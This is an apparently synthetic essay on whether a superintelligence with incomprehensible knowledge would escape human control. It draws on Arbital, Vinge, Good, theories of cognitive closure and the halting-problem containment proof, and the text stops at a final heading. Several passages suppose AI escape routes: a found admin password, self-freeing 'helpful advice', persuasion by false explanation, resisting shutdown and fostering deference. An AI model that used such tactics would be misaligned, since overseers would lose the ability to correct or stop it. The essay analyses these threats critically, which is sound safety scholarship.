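# Would an AI with knowledge beyond human comprehension escape human control?

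## The claim and the steps it depends on

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms the best humans in practically every cognitive field, would escape human control because it would know things people cannot understand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, illustrates the idea with an air conditioner. Somebody in the 10th century who wanted to cool a house could think of building it in a colder place or leading a stream through the living room. If they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything, because they would not know that the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure or that electricity can drive a compressor.

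Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a reference website about AI theory to which Yudkowsky contributed, sets the same scenario in the 11th century and introduces a term for it. A system is strongly uncontainable when it can use strategies that we would not expect to work even if someone showed them to us in advance, because we don't know the facts that make them work. Ordinary uncontainability only requires that the system have options we did not think of.

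Arbital's version of the example shows that a missing fact can hide a good strategy from an intelligent person, but not that the fact would stay out of reach or that the person could never tell whether the air conditioner worked. This version assumes that nobody switches the air conditioner on or explains it. Otherwise, the householder would soon feel cold air, and a patient teacher could probably get the physics across. A chimpanzee would be worse off because no lesson would help it, and writers who expect AI to be forever beyond us must assume that people are in the chimpanzee's position.

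In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) quotes two reasons Yudkowsky gives to expect strong uncontainability. First, some domains are rich and only partly known. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and the ways people have found to exploit it often came as a surprise, so more probably remain. Second, people in the 10th century could not have set limits on what people in the 20th would do, even though they belonged to the same species. Yudkowsky also asks why our generation should be the first to know the true laws of the universe.

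He contrasts this with domains we know well. Chemists have observed the rules of their subject with great precision and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so even an arbitrarily intelligent system should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that such a large universe shows no sign of other civilisations, is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow faster-than-light travel, because such travel would make the absence of visitors harder to explain.

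The appeal to history is the most striking of these arguments and also the loosest. The advance from 10th-century to 20th-century knowledge took a thousand years of experiments and new instruments, and the comparison doesn't show how much of that work a system could do by thinking alone. The point about psychology is harder to dismiss, since any system that talks to people already has access to the subject.

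### The five steps

Control, for present purposes, is people's ability to direct, correct, restrict or stop a system when they choose to. The argument that superior knowledge would put an end to it runs as follows:

1. The AI has knowledge that people lack.
2. People cannot comprehend that knowledge.
3. People cannot recognise what it is worth.
4. The knowledge gives the AI decisive ability, enough to prevail over people who oppose it.
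5. The AI has both a reason and an opportunity to use that ability against human control.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks a related argument into six premises in the same way. Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. Someone who gave each of the five steps above an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. That would be the probability that every step in this argument holds, not the probability that an AI escapes human control, because control can also fail when nothing the AI knows is beyond human comprehension. For example, an AI that has found an administrator's password can use it to get around a restriction.

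Each step can also fail even if all the earlier ones hold. People may lack knowledge that they could comprehend. In an email list debate about the ideas of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Damien Sullivan passed on the remark that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. But many engineers understand it between them, and airlines can ground it when they like.

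People can recognise the worth of knowledge they don't comprehend. A householder may not understand how a room was cooled, but can still feel that it is cooler. People may also fail to recognise the worth of knowledge and be in no danger, because knowledge doesn't necessarily give its holder power over others. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them.

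Being able to overpower people would not in itself give an AI a reason to do so. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a system would try to resist being switched off if it knew that it was a computer with an off-switch and that its goals were less likely to be achieved if somebody pressed it. It would also have to be able to plan backwards from goals to actions across many fields. Carlsmith similarly separates capability, planning and strategic awareness, and he treats it as a further premise that such systems would seek power in unintended ways. People also have some control over an AI's opportunity to act against them. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI.

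### Why people might lack the knowledge

The phrase "beyond human comprehension" covers three situations that call for different remedies. People may not have learned something yet, and then teaching is enough. Learning it may take more time or effort than anyone can give, and then division of labour and computers can reduce the amount needed. Or the human mind may be unable to grasp it however long it tries, which philosophers call cognitive closure, and then nothing short of changing the mind would help.

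Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made a similar distinction between machines. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs much faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a better kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. A faster mind would produce more than people could read, but only a better kind of mind would produce ideas they could never understand.

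Yampolskiy's arguments are mostly about the length of explanations, though his conclusions go further. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls an AI's decision incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He describes a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights it acquires in training) that approves or refuses mortgages based on a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred facts and all the weights is accurate but of little use. One that names the two most important facts is readable, but it leaves out 98 others that contributed and might have changed the decision. The trade-off between accuracy and readability is even sharper in a network with billions of weights.

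The difficulty is real, and part of it is mathematical, because some data have no exact description shorter than the data itself. But full accuracy is a very high standard. Yampolskiy himself points out that most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, and that people in split-brain experiments make up explanations for what they have already done. Managers supervise and dismiss people even though nobody has a fully accurate explanation of a colleague's decisions.

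His case for a gap that no effort could close is weaker. He supposes that each concept requires some minimum intelligence, and predicts a barrier at an IQ of about 250 because no person has ever tested that high. But IQ scores rank people against each other, so they provide no scale for the difficulty of ideas.

### Checking an answer without understanding it

A person who cannot follow how a system reached an answer may still be able to check it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A player who would never have found the sacrifice can go through the possible replies and confirm that each one loses. The player then knows the move is right without knowing how the program found it. Yampolskiy also holds that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating one, although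 he adds that both might be beyond the smartest human.

Knowing what an answer is useful for is separate from being able to check or understand it. Greek geometers proved theorems about the ellipse some eighteen centuries before Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses. They could check every line of their proofs but had no idea of that use. Conversely, a householder can know what an air conditioner is for without understanding how it works.

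Checking matters more than understanding for control, because an overseer who can tell good answers from bad ones can reject the bad ones. Advait Sarkar, of Microsoft Research and the University of Cambridge, accepts that explanation may never catch up with the complexity of AI models. He considers this "less problematic than it seems", since a model can be useful even when both it and the explanation of it are incorrect. His point is fair for answers whose quality shows up quickly in use, but it helps much less with a drug whose side effects appear after ten years or a plan whose failure nobody could reverse.

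### Predicting a better player

Part of the claim's appeal comes from an argument about chess. Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world champion in 1997. If you could predict exactly where it would move, you could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot predict all the moves of a stronger one. Writers on AI call this Vingean unpredictability, after Vernor Vinge. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* limits it to domains too complicated for perfect play.

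Yampolskiy turns the argument into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out little more than prediction that is both exact and consistent. A beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

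A reader of the Arbital page raised another objection, that anyone could work out Deep Blue's exact moves by following its program with pencil and paper. This is true, and Arbital allows for it by referring to prediction without machine aid, but the work would take impossibly long. Deep Blue's advantage over a person with a pencil therefore lies only in the length of the calculation, since the person could in principle follow every step.

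You can sometimes predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the moves. *Vingean uncertainty*, a companion page, illustrates this with an imaginary opponent. Suppose that Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you, not knowing which it will choose, give each a probability of 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. On every turn you have the same expectations about both programs' moves, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Because you cannot trace every line of play to its end, your beliefs about the moves do not settle your beliefs about the outcome. Knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win therefore gives you information that your probabilities leave out.

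When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move is better than you believed, because Deep Blue rated it above all the alternatives. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so you can expect to win sooner.

*Vingean uncertainty* rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds superior to our own. But predicting what such a mind will achieve depends on knowing its aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win chess games because they had built it to do so. If a system's aim is unknown, the same reasoning predicts only that it will tend to achieve that aim, which is bad news for people who want to stop it.

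### How the domain limits surprise

People can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even the most intelligent machine imaginable can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies. Chess leaves far more room for superior play, and a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also notes, however, that the novice knows the program will not reach out and upset the board. The same program can therefore be uncontainable in one domain and containable in another.

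Arbital calls a problem rich when more computing power keeps yielding better solutions. Tic-tac-toe is not rich because players can explore it completely. A problem with only one good solution is not rich either if all other options are equally bad, because nothing guides the search. A far more intelligent system might do no better than a person on such a problem. In rich domains with rules we have not discovered, we cannot confidently set a low limit on a system's success. However, surprising strategies alone do not show that a system is superior, because a system less competent than a person can also produce them if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

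Even tic-tac-toe is safe only as long as the player can act only on the grid. Arbital describes an imaginary player that uses its transistors as a radio, connects to the Internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The story is far-fetched, but every computer is in a physical world that allows many more actions than any game, so an estimate of what a system can do has to cover everything it can affect.

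### Breaking out and giving way

Escape from control means a lasting loss of the ability to direct or stop a system. It can happen through a breakout, in which the system gets around its restrictions, or through deference, in which people grow so used to following advice they cannot check that they can no longer do otherwise.

In a thought experiment, Vinge imagines a prisoner under house arrest with a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years in the house take about five minutes outside. Vinge argues that over some years of its own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. The escape depends on the masters deferring to that advice. The prisoner's only advantage is speed. It has years to compose advice that the masters may study for an hour, so nothing in the advice has to be beyond their comprehension.

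Losing control through deference doesn't require the last of the five steps. A system with no plans of its own, and no reason to resist anyone, could still end up making decisions that people have forgotten how to make. The mathematician I. J. Good (1962) thought it desirable to eventually have only one machine "oracle", under the control of the United Nations. Vinge worried that designers of decision aids were making them too "oracular", and wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Following expert advice becomes a loss of control when refusing it is no longer practical, for instance because nobody else can do the work. Patients who follow a doctor's advice keep control because they can still change doctors.

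### How the idea developed

Good (1966) gave the idea its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and reasoned that it could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that writers who quote the passage often drop this condition. The condition matters because people would be deferring to the machine on how to restrain it, and would have to judge its advice. In his abstract, Good expected that theory would partly explain the behaviour of the first such machine, but he declined to guess what principles later ones would work on.

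Vinge made the unknowability central. He reported in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and he ended his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond our comprehension. In the 1998 debate he put the point more cautiously, describing progress as "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Earlier in the same debate, Hal Finney had taken up a popular analogy, that superhuman minds would be as far beyond us as we are beyond insects. He pointed out that even insects predict some human behaviour, since butterflies avoid people as they avoid other large animals, and lice thrive on us. He was right, but a butterfly's ability to avoid people gives it no control over them.

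The philosopher Nick Bostrom also doubted that the world after superintelligence would be wholly unpredictable. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that its makers could influence its values, and so could roughly foresee the world it would produce. His argument leaves a different difficulty, because the makers would have to know which values they had actually given it.

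Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, who have since pressed the case hardest, disagree about whether the problem is permanent. Yampolskiy concludes that AI's unpredictability means it can never be 100% safe, though it could be made safer. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says human science could solve every difficulty he lists if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects people to have neither. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), his 2025 book with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argues that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Kraus reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), whose title states his verdict. On Yudkowsky's view, we could lose control even of an AI whose knowledge we are able to understand, if we fail to learn it in time.

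## Whether some knowledge is closed to human minds

People who lack only the time to understand something can sometimes get more of it by postponing a decision or training specialists in advance. Neither would help with cognitive closure, which would leave human minds unable to understand something however long they had. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn have made the best-known arguments that human minds are closed to parts of the world. They wrote about human science and consciousness, but if they are right, an AI with a different kind of mind might know things that no one could teach us.

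### The argument from biology

In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) compares limits on thought to limits on physical growth. The genes that allow a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. Chomsky expects that whatever makes us good at some kinds of thinking likewise makes us incapable of others. Rats, for example, can learn complicated mazes but can't be trained to turn right at every prime number, because they don't have the concept of a prime number.

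Chomsky calls a question a "problem" if our species could in principle answer it, and a "mystery" if we never could. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that we cannot, though Chomsky adds that we can sometimes copy them with instruments. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, Chomsky and Moro suggest that the mysteries for humans include how people decide to lift a finger and how they choose what to say. Chomsky also remarks there that we can run because our bodies are not built for flying, but people do fly in machines that they designed without any change to their brains.

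Fodor's argument doesn't depend on biology. Vlerick (2014) sets it out in steps in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*. Human minds have some built-in structure, since something without any, such as a brick, can't learn. A mind with built-in structure is limited in the beliefs it can entertain. These limits put some important truths out of its reach, so there are important truths that human minds cannot reach. Fodor calls a mind with these limits "epistemically bounded". His reasoning covers every finite mind, so an AI would also be unable to grasp some truths, and people might be able to grasp things that it could not.

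Vlerick argues that limits on the beliefs we can form don't imply that any truths are beyond our reach. Alien scientists might represent the world in ways that we could never use, but they might be representing things that we can represent in some other way. In quantum mechanics, for example, most physicists describe the state of a particle with a vector, while a few use a quite different mathematical object called a Wigner function, and both methods give the same predictions. Someone who could only ever learn one of these methods would still have access to all of the quantum world. Vlerick concludes that limits on thought make closure possible but not certain, and the rat shows that closure does sometimes occur.

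### McGinn's argument from consciousness

McGinn gave closure its name and its usual definition in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if it cannot grasp that property or theory with the ways it has of forming concepts. He imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the 18th-century philosopher David Hume thought ours were. Such a mind could never think of atoms. It might still notice that something about the objects around it needed explaining, but it would stay puzzled forever.

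McGinn thinks that we are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that we can't reach that property through introspection, which reveals our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, or by studying the brain itself. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He later proposed that we fail because people understand things by breaking them into basic elements and finding the laws by which these combine, and consciousness cannot be understood that way. Vlerick doubts that all existing science fits this description, and mentions economics, climate science and epidemiology as exceptions.

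Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of using "understanding" in two senses. He wants to prove that people can never possess the true theory of consciousness, but much of his evidence is about bewilderment, such as his remark that the head "spins in theoretical disarray" when we think about the subject. Bewilderment suggests that we would have trouble grasping the true theory, but it doesn't show that we could never write it down and find that it worked. This is a good criticism, though it doesn't refute his argument about introspection and the brain.

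McGinn's list of problems closed to human minds matters more for controlling AI than his argument that they are closed. The list includes consciousness, the self, free will and the nature of meaning. It is hard to see how solving these would help an AI break into a computer or resist being switched off. His argument gives no reason to think that humans cannot understand the chemistry, engineering or psychology that such an AI would be more likely to use.

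### Wolpert on what we cannot imagine

David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, makes a much broader claim in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022). He argues that because brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, natural selection should have left us with little more intelligence than our ancestors needed to survive on the savanna. We probably lack any ability that was useless there and didn't come as a side effect of a useful one. If a complete science requires such an ability, we will never have a complete science.

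Wolpert also makes a statistical argument. None of the billions of other species that have lived on Earth has had the mental abilities needed to understand physical reality fully. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, under which something that has happened in all of n cases has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next. With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert calls the argument crude, but it has a more serious flaw. None of those species could write either, so the same calculation would imply that humans almost certainly cannot write. The rule only works if we have no reason to think that the next case differs from the others.

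Wolpert's most original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement, such as "1 + 1 = 2", is a finite string of symbols from a finite set, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Wolpert finds it suspicious that a tool that developed for conversation among early humans should be exactly what is needed to describe the universe. The match may reflect the limits of what we can describe, just as an ant that could describe the world only in pheromone trails might think they were all it needed.

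Wolpert worries that even the unity of mathematics, which many mathematicians find beautiful, may reflect the simplicity of the minds that made mathematics. Category theory, a branch of mathematics that deals with objects and the relations between them, reduces nearly all the other branches to variations on one simple structure.

The suspicion is reasonable, but ants are a poor comparison. People can use symbols to describe pheromone trails, pictures, music and computer programs, whereas ants cannot describe algebra in pheromones. Mathematicians also use finite strings of symbols to reason about infinite objects. Wolpert replies that they only point at those objects and do not have them in mind directly. This may be true, but it is hard to say what a person who had an infinite object directly in mind could do that a mathematician cannot.

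A digital computer is under the same restriction. An AI's program, the numbers it acquires in training and its outputs are all finite strings of symbols. If finite strings can capture only a small part of reality, such an AI is confined to that part too. Wolpert imagines more powerful machines, including some that would exceed the limits of all ordinary computers, but nobody has built one.

Wolpert also uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Adding one of these statements as an assumption gives a stronger system, which still leaves other true statements unproved. Wolpert concludes that however we augment our brains, there could be minds further up this sequence of systems. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, explains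 why the theorems don't transfer to people. They would apply only if people never made mistakes and reasoned purely by formal rules. A formal system of this kind can prove anything, including that 0 = 1, if it contains a single contradiction, whereas people often contradict themselves without coming to believe that 0 = 1.

Wolpert's remaining argument raises a possibility that no one can exclude. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question, and Wolpert asks whether there are equally basic ideas that we cannot conceive of. He accepts that his own essay is made of finite strings and so may be incomplete. He suggests that we might one day ask our successors, including AI systems, but we might not understand their answers.

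### Using a theory without picturing it

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, distinguish representational access from imaginative understanding, a distinction that weakens most of these arguments. Representational access means being able to state and use a correct theory of some part of the world. Imaginative understanding means grasping the theory intuitively. Mathematicians have representational access to the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. They can count its corners and work out its symmetries, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube.

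Chomsky's own history of physics illustrates the same distinction. In Isaac Newton's theory, the Sun pulls on the Earth with nothing in between, which Newton himself considered absurd. Physicists used the theory anyway. In Chomsky's view, they gave up trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. He therefore thinks the philosopher John Locke was right to call the workings of matter inconceivable to us. McGinn, looking at the same history, writes that Locke now seems to have been wrong. They disagree about what counts as understanding, but physicists can calculate a planet's position whichever of them is right.

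Quantum mechanics is a harder test, because it is further from everyday experience than Newton's gravity. Suppose a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes. Physicists assign each route a number called an amplitude and square its size to get the probability that the particle arrives. If each amplitude has a size of 1/2 and only one route is open, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. When both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes before squaring. If the amplitudes have the same sign, the probability is (1/2 + 1/2)² = 1, so the particle always arrives. If they have opposite signs, it is (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0, so opening the second route stops the particle from ever arriving.

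A student can learn this arithmetic in an afternoon, and experiments confirm it, but it won't give the student a picture of what the particle is doing. The physicist Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", and physicists don't try to agree on a true picture of a quantum state. McGinn places quantum theory just inside the limits of what humans can make sense of. If he had placed it outside, closure would be compatible with humans making some of the most accurate predictions in science.

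Intuition also improves with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe beginners who have to calculate even trivial results, and experts who often sense that an answer is wrong before they can explain why. Analogies also help people understand, and one can build on another. Newton explained the orbits of the planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain top, and Ernest Rutherford later explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system.

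The example of quantum mechanics is encouraging, but physicists had advantages that people overseeing an AI might not have. They built the theory themselves over decades, and other laboratories could repeat the experiments. An AI might present a finished theory, and people might have to act on it before anyone had tested it.

### A wall or a swamp

Arguments for closure usually concern a single unaided human brain. Boudry and colleagues reply that science rarely works that way. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but instruments can detect it. No scientist could model the climate in their head, so scientists use equations and computers. Physicists found a particle called the Higgs boson with a huge collider, and they probably understand the discovery only as a group, just as engineers understand the Boeing 747 only as a group. People can combine these aids with no obvious limit.

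The three authors imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago to show how badly a judgement based on bare brains can go wrong. The aliens note that human brains evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics unless their biology changes. Both subjects are now in textbooks, although human biology has hardly changed since.

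Boudry and colleagues therefore think that if inquiry has a limit, it will resemble a swamp more than a wall. Each step would take more effort than the last, but progress would never become impossible. They also place the burden of proof on anyone who calls something a permanent mystery to show that no possible combination of aids would bring us closer to a solution.

Nobody could meet that demand, because it covers tools that don't exist yet, so failing to meet it isn't evidence that every mystery can be solved. The three authors accept that some parts of reality may never be fully represented. The history of science is also a biased sample, because it records the questions people managed to ask. If the aliens had listed a subject no human has ever thought of, we would not know they were right.

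Another difficulty arises when the aid is itself an AI. Scientists wrote the equations in a climate model, so it makes sense to say that the model extends their minds. But if an AI reaches a conclusion by methods that nobody can follow, then for the purposes of control we shouldn't count the conclusion as something humanity knows with the AI's help, because the people overseeing the AI would be relying on it for the knowledge they need to oversee it.

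When time is short, knowledge that takes humans a long time to understand may be as much of a problem as knowledge they can never understand. If a team needs ten years to understand a system's reasoning, and the system is replaced every year, the team will never catch up, even though none of the reasoning is beyond its comprehension.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. His argument draws on the theory of computation. An adding machine can only add, but a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and enough paper could do the same by hand, as with Deep Blue's program. Deutsch concludes that other minds could surpass ours only in speed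 and memory, both of which people can increase by building machines. Chomsky cites the book as an example of the belief that progress has no bounds, which he considers mistaken.

Deutsch's argument is a good answer to Fodor. A universal computer has a definite structure, as Fodor says every mind must, yet that structure doesn't exclude any program. There are functions that no program can compute, but an AI running on an ordinary computer couldn't compute them either.

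Deutsch's argument from universality is less convincing as an account of understanding. A clerk could carry out every step of a program that translates Chinese without learning a word of the language. Deutsch also needs to show that people can always find an explanation of what the steps achieve, and that doesn't follow from universality in the computer scientist's sense.

The other weakness is that people have limited time. A person doing one step of a calculation every second, without sleeping, for 80 years would complete about 2.5 billion steps. A chip that performs a trillion steps a second does that many in 2.5 milliseconds. Deutsch could fairly reply that nobody needs to repeat every step, since a good explanation replaces many of them, as one law of gravity replaces tables of planetary positions. But not everything can be shortened this way, and nobody knows how much of what an AI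 learns could be.

Suppose an AI managing an electricity grid advises the operators to cut off a large city by tomorrow morning to keep the whole network from collapsing. The operators could perhaps work through its reasons in two years, but they have to decide tonight. Whether human beings are universal explainers makes no difference to that decision, and either following or refusing the advice could be disastrous.

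Universality is more useful to whoever decided, years earlier, to let the AI manage the grid. They could have insisted that engineers study its methods first, or kept a simpler system in reserve. If Deutsch's argument is correct, such study could succeed, but people may not fund it or wait for the results.

### The comparison with animals

McGinn holds that a monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and that we can grasp things that a monkey cannot. Vlerick and Boudry summarise his view as the claim that we are closed to certain aspects of the world much as a dog is closed to the properties of electrons. A natural extension of this ranking places AI above us, so that our understanding would compare to its understanding as a dog's or chimpanzee's compares to ours.

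The comparison does show that some minds can't grasp things that other minds find easy. But dogs have never wondered what electrons are, whereas people can put such a question into words, work on it for centuries and write down unfinished answers for others to build on. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animal minds may have fixed limits, like adding machines, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer. They offer this as a possibility, but it fits the last 40,000 years well. Human thought has expanded enormously in that time while human brains have hardly changed, and nothing similar has happened to dogs or chimpanzees.

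Wolpert accepts that language and technology have greatly enlarged the abilities we started with, but he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability. Perhaps the distance between a chimpanzee and a physicist is small compared with what lies beyond both of them. This is difficult to test without agreeing on what counts as a new kind of ability. Reading a two-thousand-year-old proof, which no other animal can do, looks like a good candidate.

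People also have better ways than dogs do of recognising the value of knowledge they don't understand. A vaccinated dog feels the needle but can't see that it has been protected from a disease. People who don't know how a vaccine works can still test it by giving it to one large group and not to another, then counting who falls ill in each. Such a test takes time and requires a result that can be measured.

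Even so, a superintelligence could outmatch us by thinking much faster and remembering far more. Language also creates a danger that animals don't face. A superintelligence could persuade a person to release it by giving a false explanation. This wouldn't work on a chimpanzee, because chimpanzees can't follow explanations.

### What follows for an AI's knowledge

If Chomsky, Fodor, McGinn or Wolpert is right, some of what an AI knows could be impossible for humans to understand. The AI would have to be able to grasp things we cannot, and none of their arguments shows that it would be. An AI that learned mainly from human writing might share many of our concepts and some of our blind spots. If it did know something we could never understand, further study would not help us understand it, and people would have to rely on restricting what the system could do and testing its results.

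If Deutsch is right, people could learn everything an AI knows, given enough time and effort. Researchers have already tried to teach chess grandmasters some of the concepts used by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than they are. People would also need the AI to teach them honestly, or a way to detect when it did not.

On Boudry and colleagues' view, people could use an AI's knowledge without understanding it, as they do with quantum mechanics. They could keep control of such a system to the extent that they could check its predictions before relying on them. For a new battery material, they could make a sample and measure how much charge it held. But no one could try out a plan to alter the whole planet's climate beforehand, because there is no second planet to test it on.

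## What mathematics proves about containing and checking a superior system

People have no second planet on which to test an AI's plan, but they might examine the AI's program and run it only if they can show that it will do no harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no general method for doing this can exist. Their proof adapts the undecidability of the halting problem, a result about computers from the 1930s.

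### The halting problem

Some programs eventually finish, or halt, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, while others run forever, such as one that starts at one and keeps adding one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no such procedure exists. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no single procedure can answer it correctly in every case.

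The usual proof assumes that somebody has written the procedure, and then derives a contradiction. Call the procedure Halt. A programmer writes a second program, Contrary, which takes the code of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program would halt if given its own code as input. If Halt returns yes, Contrary loops forever. If Halt returns no, Contrary stops. The programmer then gives Contrary its own code. Contrary now runs forever if Halt's result is that it will stop, and stops if Halt's result is that it will run forever. Halt is wrong in both cases, so nobody can write a version of it that is always right.

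### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect harm-checker. It takes a program R and an input D, and always answers correctly whether running R on D would harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes another program T with an input I and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. If T halts, it carries out a fixed procedure that harms people.

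The first step cannot hurt anyone, and HaltHarm reaches the second only if T halts on I, so it harms people exactly when T halts on I. Anyone with a perfect harm-checker could therefore find out whether T halts on I by checking whether HaltHarm is harmful. This would work for every T and every I, which would solve the halting problem. Because the halting problem is unsolvable, a perfect harm-checker is impossible.

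The proof is correct. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it could run any program, receive input as complicated as the state of the world, and harm people in at least one way. They conclude that containing it is "incomputable".

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property of what programs compute holds for some programs and not for others, no procedure can decide for every program whether it holds. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it accepts exactly one password. They infer that we may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because "display superintelligence" is a property that some programs have and others lack.

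"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" states Rice's theorem too broadly. It applies the theorem to any property that some Turing machines have and others lack. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The theorem covers only properties of what a machine computes, not how it is built, and anyone can check whether a machine has five internal states by counting them. The paper's inference that we couldn't determine whether a machine is superintelligent is also weak. People found out how strong Deep Blue was by playing chess against it, without a procedure that could rate every possible program.

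### What the proof leaves open

An undecidable problem can have many easy cases. HaltHarm is obviously dangerous if T counts down from ten, and obviously harmless if T waits for a negative number. The theorem means only that no one procedure gets every case right.

Some simple programs are hard to predict. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose T checks the even numbers one by one and stops if it finds an exception. HaltHarm will then harm people only if Goldbach was wrong, and nobody currently knows whether he was. Programmers have written this search as a Turing machine with only 25 states. The machine contains no knowledge that its programmers lack, so superior knowledge isn't what makes it hard to predict.

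The program's operators could also stay safe without solving Goldbach's problem. They could delete the second step of HaltHarm, or watch the program as it runs and cut the power if it reached that step. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as predicting harm and then blocking it, but a switch that reacts to what a program is doing needs no prediction. Real harm is harder to catch this way because it isn't labelled as it is in HaltHarm, and an email that starts a fraud can look like any other email.

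The definition is also strict in requiring a control strategy to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The theorem doesn't rule out a policy of running only programs that somebody has proved safe. That policy would exclude some safe programs, and if Goldbach's conjecture is true, the HaltHarm program that tests it would be one of them. The policy might also exclude the AI systems people most want to use.

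Time limits remove the halting problem. If a computer will be switched off after an hour, only what the program can do in that hour matters, and running an isolated copy for the same number of steps would in principle show this. The copy would need the same inputs, which is a serious difficulty for a system that deals with the outside world, but that problem is separate from undecidability.

Engineers can also design a program so that they can prove it correct, a practice called formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling but reply that it works only for restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence that helped with epidemics or poverty would need powerful sensors, a general-purpose programming language and the whole world as its input.

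People can write a countdown in a general-purpose programming language and still prove that it stops, so the language isn't the obstacle. The objection about the world is much stronger, because to prove that a system will never harm anyone, engineers would need a mathematical description of people and of everything the system could do to them, and nobody has one.

### How the five-state busy beaver was settled

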